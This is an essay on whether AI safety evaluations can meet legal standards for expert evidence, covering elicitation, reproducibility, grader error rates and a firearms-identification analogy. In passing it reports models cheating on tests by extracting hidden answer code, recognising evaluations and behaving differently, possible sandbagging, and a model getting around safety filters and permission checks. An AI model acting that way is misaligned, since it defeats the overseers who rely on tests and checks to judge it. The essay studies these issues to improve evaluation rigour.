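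The claim that a model cannot do something covers every prompt, every tool and any number of attempts, so one success would refute it but no number of failures can prove it. Such a claim is testable in Popper's sense, and courts have accepted similar ones. In *United States v. Mitchell* (2004), the Third Circuit treated the premise that no two people share a fingerprint as testable, although nobody can compare every finger in the world. But Popper considered a theory corroborated only if it had survived serious attempts to refute it. A developer that offers a model's failures as evidence of safety therefore has to show how hard its testers tried to make the model succeed.

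It also helps if the developer decided beforehand what result would change its conclusion. Anthropic concluded in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached its higher threshold for biological risk, which concerns help with novel weapons. In one exercise, graders estimated that the work people had done with the model would have taken 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, though no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic's decision but asked what higher number would have crossed the threshold. An expert defending the decision in court would need an answer, because the exercise did not test the conclusion if no score could have reversed it.

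### How hard the testers tried

Elicitation usually goes in stages. Testers begin by asking the model once, in plain words. They then improve the prompt, perhaps with worked examples. Next they build a scaffold, a program around the model that lets it run commands and see the results. They can raise the limit on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, so that the model can work for longer, and they can allow more attempts. Finally, they can train the model further, either to improve it at similar tasks or to stop it from refusing. Every stage takes time and money, and a developer can stop after any of them.

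The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has measured how much some of these stages affect scores. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) covers six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The institute gave them much larger token budgets than testers normally allow and let them submit answers repeatedly. The gains below are averages in percentage points, except the HealthBench budget gain, which is in that benchmark's own points.

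| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
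| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath test used only twelve problems. Still, a developer that stopped at the usual budget could have missed substantial gains on some subjects and almost none on others, and it could not have known which without trying a larger budget.

The gains from repeated submissions need more careful interpretation because the researchers counted a task as solved if any submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, but only 9.3 when it was not. A hacker finds out at once whether an attack has worked, but someone with five recipes for a toxin usually can't tell right away which ones work. An expert who relies on the best of many attempts should therefore explain how a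 real user would have identified it.

A plot of score against token budget is better evidence for a judge than the testers' assurance that they tried hard. On a set of 71 hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at the largest budget, 50 million tokens per attempt, so a model that failed a challenge could just have run out of tokens. On HealthBench, scores leveled off within the usual budget. A level curve is decent evidence that more effort of the same kind would not raise the score, but a different kind of effort still might. McFadyen and colleagues warn that time limits or a poor set-up can also flatten a curve. They deliberately used simple techniques, so their results show the least that elicitation can add.

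Scaffolds complicate comparisons between models. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which tested each of five models with three scaffolds, notes that a published score combines what the model can do with what the scaffold lets it do. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions on certain agent tasks. A developer might well argue in its defense that its model was no more dangerous than others already on the market, but its expert could support that claim only by testing the models with comparable effort.

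Further training matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, because anyone can then retrain it. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained them further on biology and hacking to estimate the worst case, and reported that the retrained models still fell short of its o3 model. When a developer keeps the weights private, testers can at least use a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that such a version scored within the range for one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. That description was fair, but an expert could not use the result as evidence that the model lacked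 the ability.

### Getting the same result twice

Language models normally choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a full answer the next. An expert who repeats an evaluation should therefore expect to reproduce a rate, within some margin, rather than a particular answer. McFadyen and colleagues ran every task five times under each condition and counted a task as reliably solved only if the model succeeded in at least two runs. A genuine screenshot of one dangerous answer proves that the model gave it, but not how often it would do so. Likewise, a few runs without a failure put only a loose upper limit on how often the model fails.

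A bigger difficulty is that one product name can cover several systems. Developers test snapshots taken at different points in training, with and without safeguards. Anthropic says its results come from the final snapshots unless the system card states otherwise. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable, the version open to everyone, has stronger safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. The software developer paddo writes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) that those safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, on tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for their successors. Results can also depend on how a user reaches the model. Anthropic found that safety instructions in its own chat application improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

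Evaluation results can also depend on which snapshot of a model was tested. The AI Security Institute received two snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview, and the newer snapshot became the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. An expert who relied on results from the older snapshot would have understated what the newer one could do.

Developers can also change a service after release without announcing it. When Claude Fable 5 returned in July 2026 after an export ban, users complained that it was worse. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking company found that the weights were the same but a filter was quietly sending the hardest tasks to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. An expert testing "Fable 5" that month would have measured Opus 4.8 on some tasks without realizing it. A careful expert will match the version, date, settings and safeguards to those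 the plaintiff used, which may be impossible if the developer has retired the model.

A repeatable test can still measure the wrong thing. If its questions and answers have leaked into the training data, the model may score well every time by recalling them. Leakage weakens a claim that the model has a general ability, but it hardly weakens a claim that the model lacks that ability, because having seen the answers should have made the test easier.

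Models also cheat. METR (2026) began measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Two careful laboratories could read the same transcripts and publish different scores, depending on whether they counted that run as a success, counted it as a failure or threw it out. The protocol should state the rule. (The cheating could itself be evidence of an ability, of course, if the lawsuit is about hacking.)

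### Methods that outsiders can check, and tasks that resist checking

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to the analysis code and raw data, and outsiders have used them to look for faults. Fithian recalculated the results for 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). He found that tasks that take people two minutes are about as hard for AI as tasks that take thirty minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

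*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the data on how long people take to complete tasks, on which METR's time horizon measure depends. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts. METR (2026) reported in January that changing its set of tasks lowered its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modeling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

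Outside researchers have repeated the time-horizon work, found weaknesses and measured them. That is better evidence of testability than most experts can offer, though a hostile lawyer could make it sound like a list of errors. A judge can also use these results to decide which opinions to allow. An expert could testify that horizons have been doubling every few months, but would have trouble defending one model's horizon to the nearest hour. Claims about real work would be even harder to defend. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based estimates of time horizons with what OpenAI and Google had measured inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 and 41 times too long.

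The measure depends on tasks that a computer can mark, and these are becoming too easy for models. In METR's November report on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly but "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added open-ended tasks and tasks it estimated would take people far longer than the old ones. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

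Anyone with the model and the files can repeat a test that a program marks. If METR's staff decide whether a design is useful, another laboratory's staff might disagree, so an expert would need to show that independent graders reach similar verdicts. Few people will spend weeks on a very long task to provide a comparison, so an expert may have to rely on an estimated human time, which is easier to attack than a measured one. The most informative evaluations of the strongest models may therefore be the hardest to defend as repeatable. Sometimes outsiders cannot check the conclusion at all. For example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

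### Models that recognize a test

Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested and may behave differently because of it. To check for this, Anthropic has an investigator review transcripts of a model's behavioral tests using tools that read the model's internal activity, and another model then scores the transcripts. According to the Mythos 5.2 system card, cited in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the readings connected Mythos 5.2's sense of being tested to a concrete choice it made in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

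These numbers do not mean that Mythos 5.2 would have behaved badly in 43% of the cases if it had thought they were real. The model might have been equally cautious either way, or more careful with a real person. Cheema complains that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect.

Evidence that a model can do something dangerous is hardly weakened if the model recognizes that it is being tested, because completing the task shows the ability either way. Recognition can weaken a finding of safety much more. A model that refuses requests in a test may not refuse them in ordinary use, and a model could also deliberately underperform on a test of ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic reported that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging. It also reported that the model was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and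 took this as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor.

Judges have seen a similar problem with Volkswagen, which programmed diesel cars to recognize emissions tests and run cleaner during them. The tests were repeatable, but regulators could learn very little from them about the cars' emissions on the road. If a language model also behaves differently when tested, its results are poor evidence of how it behaves in use, even if nobody intended the difference.

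A developer could answer the objection that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test by suppressing the model's internal signs of that recognition and seeing whether its behavior changes, or by comparing the test results with real use. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 at work inside the company found it getting around safety filters and broken permission checks, or starting other agents with those checks turned off, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs monitored. The users were not typical of the public, but the model was doing real work. An expert who could cite both the suppression experiment and the comparison with real use would be in a much stronger position than one who had only the test results.

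### When cross-examination is enough

A developer's lawyer will reply that no test is perfect and that courts routinely admit imperfect ones. *Daubert* left weak but admissible testimony to cross-examination, and the committee told judges not to nitpick. The lawyer will also argue that if the system card discloses the limits of the testing, the plaintiff can read them to the jury.

This works when the expert's opinion stays within those limits. Suppose an expert testifies that the released version completed none of forty hacking tasks in twenty attempts each, with a stated scaffold and token budget, and that its partial progress had leveled off well before the budget ran out. Excluding that testimony would be hard to justify, because the plaintiff's lawyer can ask why nobody tried further training or a better scaffold, and jurors can decide how much that matters.

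Disclosing that the elicitation may have been incomplete is not an adequate defense when the same expert concludes that the model could not have helped anyone break into a computer. The possible incompleteness is a reason to doubt that conclusion, and under Rule 702(d) the judge must resolve that doubt before admitting the testimony.

Cross-examination also works poorly when nobody has measured the problem. Jurors can allow for a time horizon that might be 28% to 47% too low. But if an expert concedes only that the model may have recognized the test and behaved better because of it, jurors cannot tell whether to discount the result slightly or ignore it. Since the developer bears the burden, an effect of unknown size should count against the developer, particularly if its own researchers had the tools to estimate the effect and did not.

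## The error rate of an evaluation

If a system card reports that a model gave harmful answers to 2% of the requests in a test, 2% is the model's failure rate. The Daubert factor concerns the "known or potential rate of error" of the method, which for an evaluation is how often it leads testers to call a dangerous model safe or a safe model dangerous. A breathalyzer might find that 2% of drivers are over the limit, but its error rate is how often it is wrong about a driver. Lawyers could easily confuse the two numbers, because every evaluation produces a failure rate for the model and hardly anyone has tried to measure the error rate of the evaluation itself.

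The error rate that matters depends on who offers the result. A developer relying on a finding that its model is safe needs to show that such evaluations rarely miss a dangerous model, while a plaintiff relying on a finding of danger needs to show that they rarely raise false alarms. A low rate of one error does not guarantee a low rate of the other, since a test that labeled every model dangerous would never miss a dangerous one but would raise a false alarm for every safe one.

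### Finding out how often an evaluation is wrong

To measure the error rate, researchers need models already known to be dangerous or safe, and they have very few. Developers replace their models every few months, and experts can disagree about how much help from a model counts as serious. I doubt any developer could now tell a court what share of dangerous models its biological evaluations would miss.

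One way to measure an evaluation's error rate is to plant test cases with known answers. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) recommended this method for forensic science in 2016. In these "black-box" studies, as PCAST called them, researchers give examiners samples whose source only the researchers know, and count the wrong answers. An AI laboratory could similarly train some models to have a dangerous ability and conceal it, mix them with models that lack it, and send them all to evaluators who do not know which is which.

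Anthropic ran a small exercise of this kind in 2025, using a hidden objective instead of a dangerous ability. Three of four teams of investigators found the objective, and the fourth had less access to the model. Even if the teams had worked under equal conditions, one miss in four would be compatible with a true miss rate as high as 75%. A useful study would need dozens of models with planted abilities, and critics would still ask whether an ability that researchers hid deliberately is as easy to find as one that arose in ordinary training.

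Later incidents could also reveal errors, but they would give a biased count. If a developer releases a model as safe and someone uses it in an attack, the evaluation may have missed something. If nothing happens, the model may be harmless, or nobody capable may have tried to misuse it. False alarms are even harder to find, because a developer that judges a model dangerous will usually add safeguards or hold it back, and then nobody learns what would have happened otherwise.

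A judge can still admit a method whose error rate is unknown, because no single Daubert factor is decisive, but the expert's position is better if they can measure parts of the error. The error from testing a limited sample of requests and the error from imperfect grading are both fairly easy to measure. Poor elicitation or a model that recognizes the test adds more error, so the measured parts are best treated as a minimum.

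### What a sample of answers can support

Suppose testers send a model 200 requests and get 10 harmful answers, a rate of 5%. Another 200 requests chosen in the same way would probably give a slightly different rate. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of trials. Here it is about 1.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, from 2% to 8%. If a rival's model gave harmful answers to 7% of requests on an equally large test, the difference could easily be due to chance.

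That calculation assumes the requests are independent. Testers often write a few scenarios and reword each one several times, and a model that answers one version will probably answer the others. A common correction divides the number of requests by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of versions of each scenario and r is the correlation between their results. With 20 scenarios, ten versions of each and a correlation of 0.5, the 200 requests give about as much information as 36 independent ones. The interval around 5% then runs from zero to about 12%.

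Developers will most want to rely on tests with no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of no failures is about 3/n, so zero failures in 200 trials allow a true rate of up to 1.5%. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce about 15,000 harmful answers. If the 200 trials gave only as much information as 36 independent ones, the limit would rise to about 8%.

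PCAST used the same reasoning for forensic tests. It calculated that zero errors in 100 tries would still allow an error rate as high as 1.9% to 3.2%, depending on which standard formula the expert used, and it considered any of these figures suitable for a jury. An expert who tells jurors only that a model "never failed" in testing leaves out the upper limit on its error rate, which they need.

People who want a harmful answer can also ask more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Over 100 attempts, that chance is 63% if p is 1%, and 78% if p is 1.5%, the highest rate consistent with 200 attempts that produced no harmful answers. A developer could therefore report a perfect score on single attempts even though a persistent user would have a good chance of getting a harmful answer.

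The formula can also exaggerate the danger. If 1% of prompts always work and the rest never do, repeating the same prompt 100 times is no better than trying it once. But an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than the formula predicts. An attack success rate from single attempts cannot show which case is closer to the truth, so the expert should run repeated attempts to find out.

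Running many tests also makes a false alarm more likely. If a plaintiff's expert runs 20 independent tests on a safe model, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. A judge should ask how many unreported tests the expert ran. Clean results can also be wrong, since an uplift study with too few participants can easily miss a real effect.

### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

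These calculations assume that somebody has labeled every answer correctly. When an LLM grader does the labeling, its accuracy has two parts. Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful answers that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests:

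true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and flags 7% of a model's answers. The formula gives a harmful-answer rate of 0.02/0.85, or about 2.4%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 24 are harmful, and the grader flags about 21 of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 976 harmless answers, or about 49. About 70% of the flagged answers are therefore harmless.

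With a grader this accurate, the raw score overstates the true rate when that rate is below one third and understates it when it is above. A plaintiff therefore cannot assume that grading errors concealed harm. If harmful answers are rare, the errors probably made the model look worse than it was.

However, the correction is very sensitive to the grader's specificity. In this example, the corrected rate would be zero if specificity were 93% and 4.6% if it were 97%. Testers estimate specificity by having people label a sample of the answers, so the size of that sample matters. If they had checked the grader on 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers before it scored the 1,000, the interval that Lee and colleagues recommend would run from zero to about 7%. Checking 1,000 harmless answers instead of 100 would lower the upper limit to about 5%.

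*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows that researchers can measure a language model's grading errors and properly correct for them. It used a model to decide whether points from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. The researchers checked the model on 164 pairs of points, found a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%, and used these rates to correct the results for 65,704 pairs. To calculate the uncertainty, they resampled whole papers, because pairs from the same paper are not independent. A safety evaluation could use the same procedure, with scenarios in place of papers.

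Researchers disagree about whether one check of a grader is enough for several models. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works on a different mix of answers if the grader's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is truly right or wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler 2026) examines the case where they also depend on which model wrote the answer. It scores a grader by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is zero for a grader no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. On a set of biology questions, the same grader scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Applying one model's correction to both could lead to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better.

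A developer that argues its model was no more dangerous than its competitors' should check the automated grader's accuracy separately on each model. A developer that validated the grader on last year's model should also check it on this year's. A plaintiff's expert could do this cheaply by having people label a few hundred of the new model's answers and comparing their labels with the grader's.

Few published evaluations seem to include any of this. Lee and colleagues write that evaluations using LLM graders typically report a single figure with no confidence interval, and Fiedler describes uncorrected scores without intervals as common practice. No survey appears to have counted how many evaluations are exceptions. If the developer kept the model's answers, a missing interval is easier to fix than most problems an expert could face.

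### How often graders agree with people

Several studies compared LLM graders with people on whether a model's output was unsafe. They covered models that process sound and images (*Omni-SafetyBench*, 2025), agents that change themselves as they work (*Your Agent May Misevolve*, 2025), and simulated counseling conversations (*MHSafeEval*, 2026). They also covered models' written reasoning as well as their final answers (*Chain of Risk*, 2026), harmful requests that varied in wording and language (*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, 2026), and persuasive attacks in three Indian languages (*IndicSafeEval*, 2026).

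Most of them report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement), so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Study | What people checked | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| *Omni-SafetyBench* | 500 responses, against a majority vote of five graders | 0.78 |
| *Your Agent May Misevolve* | 25 cases for each of two models | 0.72 and 0.82 |
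| *MHSafeEval* | 100 counseling dialogues | 0.33 to 0.39 |
| *Chain of Risk* | 80 samples | 0.71 for reasoning, 0.74 for final answers |
| *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* | 185 responses in English, Chinese or a mixture | 0.86 |
| *IndicSafeEval* | Responses in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi | 0.84, 0.84 and 0.81 |

Apart from the counseling study, these are decent results, and people don't always agree with each other either. The human labelers in *Omni-SafetyBench* agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.84, and in *Chain of Risk* graders agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other.

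A simple percentage of agreement can be misleading when graders flag few responses. In the study of reworded requests, a second company's model regraded 250 responses and agreed with the first grader on 95.2% of them. Their kappa on unsafe responses, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.67. Each grader flagged roughly 8% of the responses, and two graders flagging that many at random would agree about 85% of the time. By my calculation, the graders agreed on only a little over half of the responses that either one had flagged. A lawyer who hears "95% agreement" in a deposition should ask how often the graders agreed on the flagged responses.

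The counseling study had the opposite mix. The grader caught 91.5% to 95.2% of the responses that experts considered harmful, and overall agreement was between 77.9% and 86.8%. Because kappa was so low, the grader must also have flagged a large share of the responses that experts considered harmless. If a plaintiff used this grader to show how often a chatbot gave harmful advice, the uncorrected figure could be far too high.

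The correction requires the grader's sensitivity and specificity, which kappa alone does not provide, and a grader's accuracy in one subject may not hold in another. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that graders were generally poor at recognizing unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at recognizing explicit harm such as violence. Different graders also gave conflicting verdicts on the same material. In a suit over bad medical or financial advice, results from a grader validated only on violent content would be weak evidence. Parties have already disputed an LLM grader in the *Mosaic* copyright litigation, though not over safety testing.

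### Firearms identification and the 2016 report

Firearms identification is the best-known method whose error rate courts have had to examine closely. Examiners fire test bullets from a suspect's gun and compare them under a microscope with bullets from the crime scene. They report an identification if the marks on the bullets agree well enough, an elimination if they clearly differ, and otherwise one of three grades of "inconclusive". The method does not set how many marks must match for an identification, so examiners decide for themselves how much agreement is enough.

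For decades, firearms examiners cited studies in which participants made almost no errors. PCAST found that many of these studies were much easier than real cases. In a closed-set study, every questioned bullet comes from one of the guns supplied, so an examiner can succeed by picking the closest match. Four such studies together had 2 false identifications in more than 10,000 answers. PCAST found only one properly designed study, which the Ames Laboratory, a federal research laboratory, completed in 2014. In that study, the gun that fired a cartridge case might not be among those supplied. Examiners made 22 false identifications in 2,178 comparisons of cartridge cases from different guns, and called another 735 inconclusive.

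Excluding inconclusive answers, the false positive rate was 1 in 66, and it could reasonably have been as high as 1 in 46. PCAST thought a reliable method should have a false positive rate below 5%, and perhaps well below. It still concluded that firearms identification fell short of scientific validity, because a single study could not show that the result was reproducible, but it left admissibility to the courts. The FBI and firearms examiners objected to the review, but when PCAST asked for studies it had overlooked, the Justice Department eventually had none to offer. The OSAC Firearms and Toolmarks Subcommittee's *Response to the PCAST Call for Additional References* argued that PCAST was wrong to dismiss earlier studies merely because it could not calculate a false positive rate from them.

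Five of the 218 examiners in the Ames study made 20 of the 22 false identifications. The average of 1 in 66 describes hardly any of them, because most made no such error in the study and a few made several. AI evaluations could have the same problem if some laboratories or graders are much less accurate than others.

### How to count "inconclusive"

A second Ames study, completed in 2020, tested 173 examiners. They wrongly matched 0.7% of the bullets that came from different guns, but called 65.3% of them inconclusive. When examiners later received the same non-matching bullets again without being told, they chose the same category about 65% of the time, compared with 31% when the bullets went to a different examiner.

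Justice Gould of Maryland's supreme court explained the counting problem with a simple example in his dissent in *Abruquah v. State* (2023). An examiner looks at 30 sets of bullets, makes one error, correctly decides 19 sets and calls 10 inconclusive. The error rate is:

- 3.3% if inconclusive answers count as acceptable (1 in 30)
- 5% if they are left out altogether (1 in 20)
- 36.7% if they count as errors (11 in 30)

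The Ames researchers used the first method. PCAST preferred the second, because prosecutors normally rely on an identification and jurors need to know how often identifications are wrong. The defense's expert, the law professor David Faigman, argued for the third. He said that every set had a correct answer, so "I don't know" counted as an error, as it would on a true-or-false exam. By his count, the second Ames study had an error rate of 53% for bullets.

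I think the second method is the most sensible when the expert has reported a definite conclusion, but it does not address the suspicion that examiners behave differently in studies. If they call hard cases inconclusive when researchers are watching but identify a gun in similar cases at work, the study's error rate is too low whichever method is used.

### Abruquah and later rulings

Kobina Abruquah's roommate was shot dead in 2012. At Abruquah's trial for the murder, a firearms examiner testified without qualification that four bullets and a fragment had come from Abruquah's revolver. Maryland's supreme court reviewed the testimony under the Daubert standard, which the state had adopted in 2020.

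In *Kobina Ebo Abruquah v. State of Maryland*, the court held by four votes to three that the trial judge should not have allowed the unqualified opinion. It vacated the conviction and ordered a new trial. Chief Justice Fader (2023) called the low false positive rate by far the most persuasive evidence for the prosecution, but found that the record did not show the rate to be reliable in actual casework. He observed that treating as errors only the inconclusive answers closest to an identification would raise the false positive rate for bullets from 0.7% to 10.13%. Accuracy also depended on the gun. Examiners correctly identified 89.7% of matching bullets from Beretta pistols but only 56.6% from Rugers, and the court had almost no information about revolvers like Abruquah's.

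The examiner could still testify that the marks were consistent with that revolver. The court objected because he had told the jury more than the studies supported.

Gould replied that the majority had no evidence that examiners used "inconclusive" to avoid mistakes. The examiners' instructions in the second study had not told them how the researchers would count that answer. He pointed out that even without the inconclusive answers, the false positive rate in the first Ames study was only 1.52%. In a separate dissent, Justice Hotten argued that the majority had substituted its own judgment for the trial judge's. The examiners' professional association, AFTE, endorsed Gould's analysis of the error rates.

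Other courts have ruled differently, and many of their rulings limit what an examiner may say without excluding the examiner altogether. In *United States of America v. Odell Tony Adams*, a federal gun case in Oregon, Mosman (2020) excluded most of the disputed testimony under *Daubert* and allowed only limited observations about the marks. In *State v. Adams*, an unrelated case, Oregon's appeals court reversed a conviction because the state had not shown the method to be scientifically valid (Egan, 2025). The court reasoned in part that "each practitioner has a different rate of error", and repeated this in a later case (Court of Appeals of Oregon, 2025). Oregon's supreme court then agreed to review *State v. Adams*. In February, the Colorado Supreme Court (2026) agreed to decide whether the method is admissible at all.

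A Maryland appeals court applied *Abruquah* to reverse Mickens's convictions in a double killing, according to a Maryland Courts opinion. But Mealey's *Maryland Firearms Examiner's Testimony Is Admissible Under Abruquah, Court Says* (2025) reported that a court allowed another examiner to testify that a single unknown gun could not be excluded as the source of evidence from two crime scenes. Cautious wording can therefore decide whether testimony is admitted, even when the error rate remains disputed.

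### How far the comparison holds

An evaluation expert can expect similar limits. By analogy with *Abruquah*, a judge could let the expert testify that the test results were consistent with a model lacking a dangerous ability, but not that the model lacked it. An error rate measured on one model also may not apply to the next, just as error rates may differ between gun brands.

*Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar point about programs that interpret DNA mixtures. Their accuracy depends on factors such as the number of contributors and the amount of DNA in the sample. The paper argues that defense lawyers should be able to test a program on inputs like those in their client's case, because an overall error rate may not apply to that case and reading the source code will not reveal the rate that does. In a chatbot suit,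 the relevant error rate might be that of the developer's grader on long conversations with a distressed user, even if the grader was excellent on single questions.

Inconclusive results are easier to handle in AI evaluations, because a developer has to decide what to do about them. Suppose researchers planted 20 dangerous models, and evaluators flagged 12, cleared one and called seven inconclusive. The miss rate is 5% if inconclusive results count as correct, 7.7% if they are excluded, and 40% if they count as misses. If the developer treats every inconclusive model as dangerous and adds full safeguards, the seven cause no more risk than the 12 that were flagged. If it releases them as safe, they should count as misses. A court could therefore decide how to count them by looking at the developer's release policy, which has no equivalent in a firearms laboratory.

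The comparison with firearms identification is weakest on the supply of test cases. Researchers can buy 25 pistols and fire thousands of bullets whose source is certain, but they have no comparable collection of dangerous models. Evaluations also change too quickly for slow validation studies. A developer's conclusion that its model is safe usually has no measured error rate for the parties to argue over, whereas firearms identification had one. That should make a judge more cautious about admitting the conclusion, though I would not exclude it for lacking a rate if the expert reported the sampling and grading errors and kept the opinion narrow.

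A false identification can send an innocent person to prison, and the Maryland court said it considered the error rate in that light. Most suits over AI, by contrast, will be civil, and neither side will risk prison. A judge might reasonably tolerate more uncertainty in a civil case, although the burden of showing reliability is the same.

Some evaluation evidence needs no error rate of this kind. A genuine transcript in which the model gives working instructions for an attack directly shows that the model can give them. It is more like firing a suspect's gun to show that it works than like matching a bullet to the gun.

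## Peer review, standards and general acceptance

Hardly anyone can state the error rate of an AI evaluation, so judges will probably rely more on peer review, controlling standards and general acceptance, the Daubert factors that concern other experts' opinion of the method.

### What the reviewers saw

The Supreme Court valued peer review in *Daubert* because scrutiny by other scientists makes it more likely that someone will find a flaw. The Court did not require publication, since a sound method may be too new to have been published.

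The Reference Manual's chapter on AI, *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (Baker and Hobart, 2025), gives an example of what outsiders can find. It describes a Stanford program that diagnosed tuberculosis from chest X-rays better than doctors did. Other researchers noticed that the program gave higher scores to images from portable machines. Hospitals use portable machines on patients who are already very ill, so the shortcut worked, but it had nothing to do with the lungs.

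Many of the tests in system cards have been peer reviewed. Cybench, the set of hacking challenges on which Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 100%, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, and HarmBench, a widely used red-teaming test, appeared at ICML in 2024. Referees for both conferences reviewed the design of the test and the results in the paper, but not how developers later ran the test with their own models, prompts and scoring.

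Developers also change the tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory procedures from the research organization FutureHouse. When OpenAI tested its o3 model, it replaced the multiple-choice answers with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. The change probably improved the test, but an expert could not cite the original publication as proof that scientists had reviewed OpenAI's version.

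System cards do not normally go through peer review, although they often look like scientific papers. McCaslin and colleagues write that the cards frequently omit basic details about methods. Developers sometimes claim that a model beats the average human without defining how expert those humans were. They may also report results only for a model with its safeguards on, which makes it look less dangerous than it would be if users bypassed them. The people who run and check the tests often work to tight commercial deadlines.

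An outside evaluator's report can supply some of the missing scrutiny, depending on what the evaluator did. If it ran its own tests on the model, it produced a useful second result but did not review the first. METR came closer to peer review in October 2025, when it published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disputed some of the reasoning. A judge could reasonably count that as peer review even without a journal. The judge should also ask who chose the reviewer, what the reviewer saw, and whether the developer could remove anything before publication, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment of October 2026.

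### Tests run for a lawsuit

A plaintiff's expert will often have to run new tests after the injury. The expert will then need what the Ninth Circuit required on remand in *Daubert*, an objective source showing that at least "a recognized minority" of scientists in the field work the same way. The court's examples included a professional association's policy statement as well as journal articles, so an expert who followed published guidance on AI evaluation step by step could cite it in place of peer-reviewed research.

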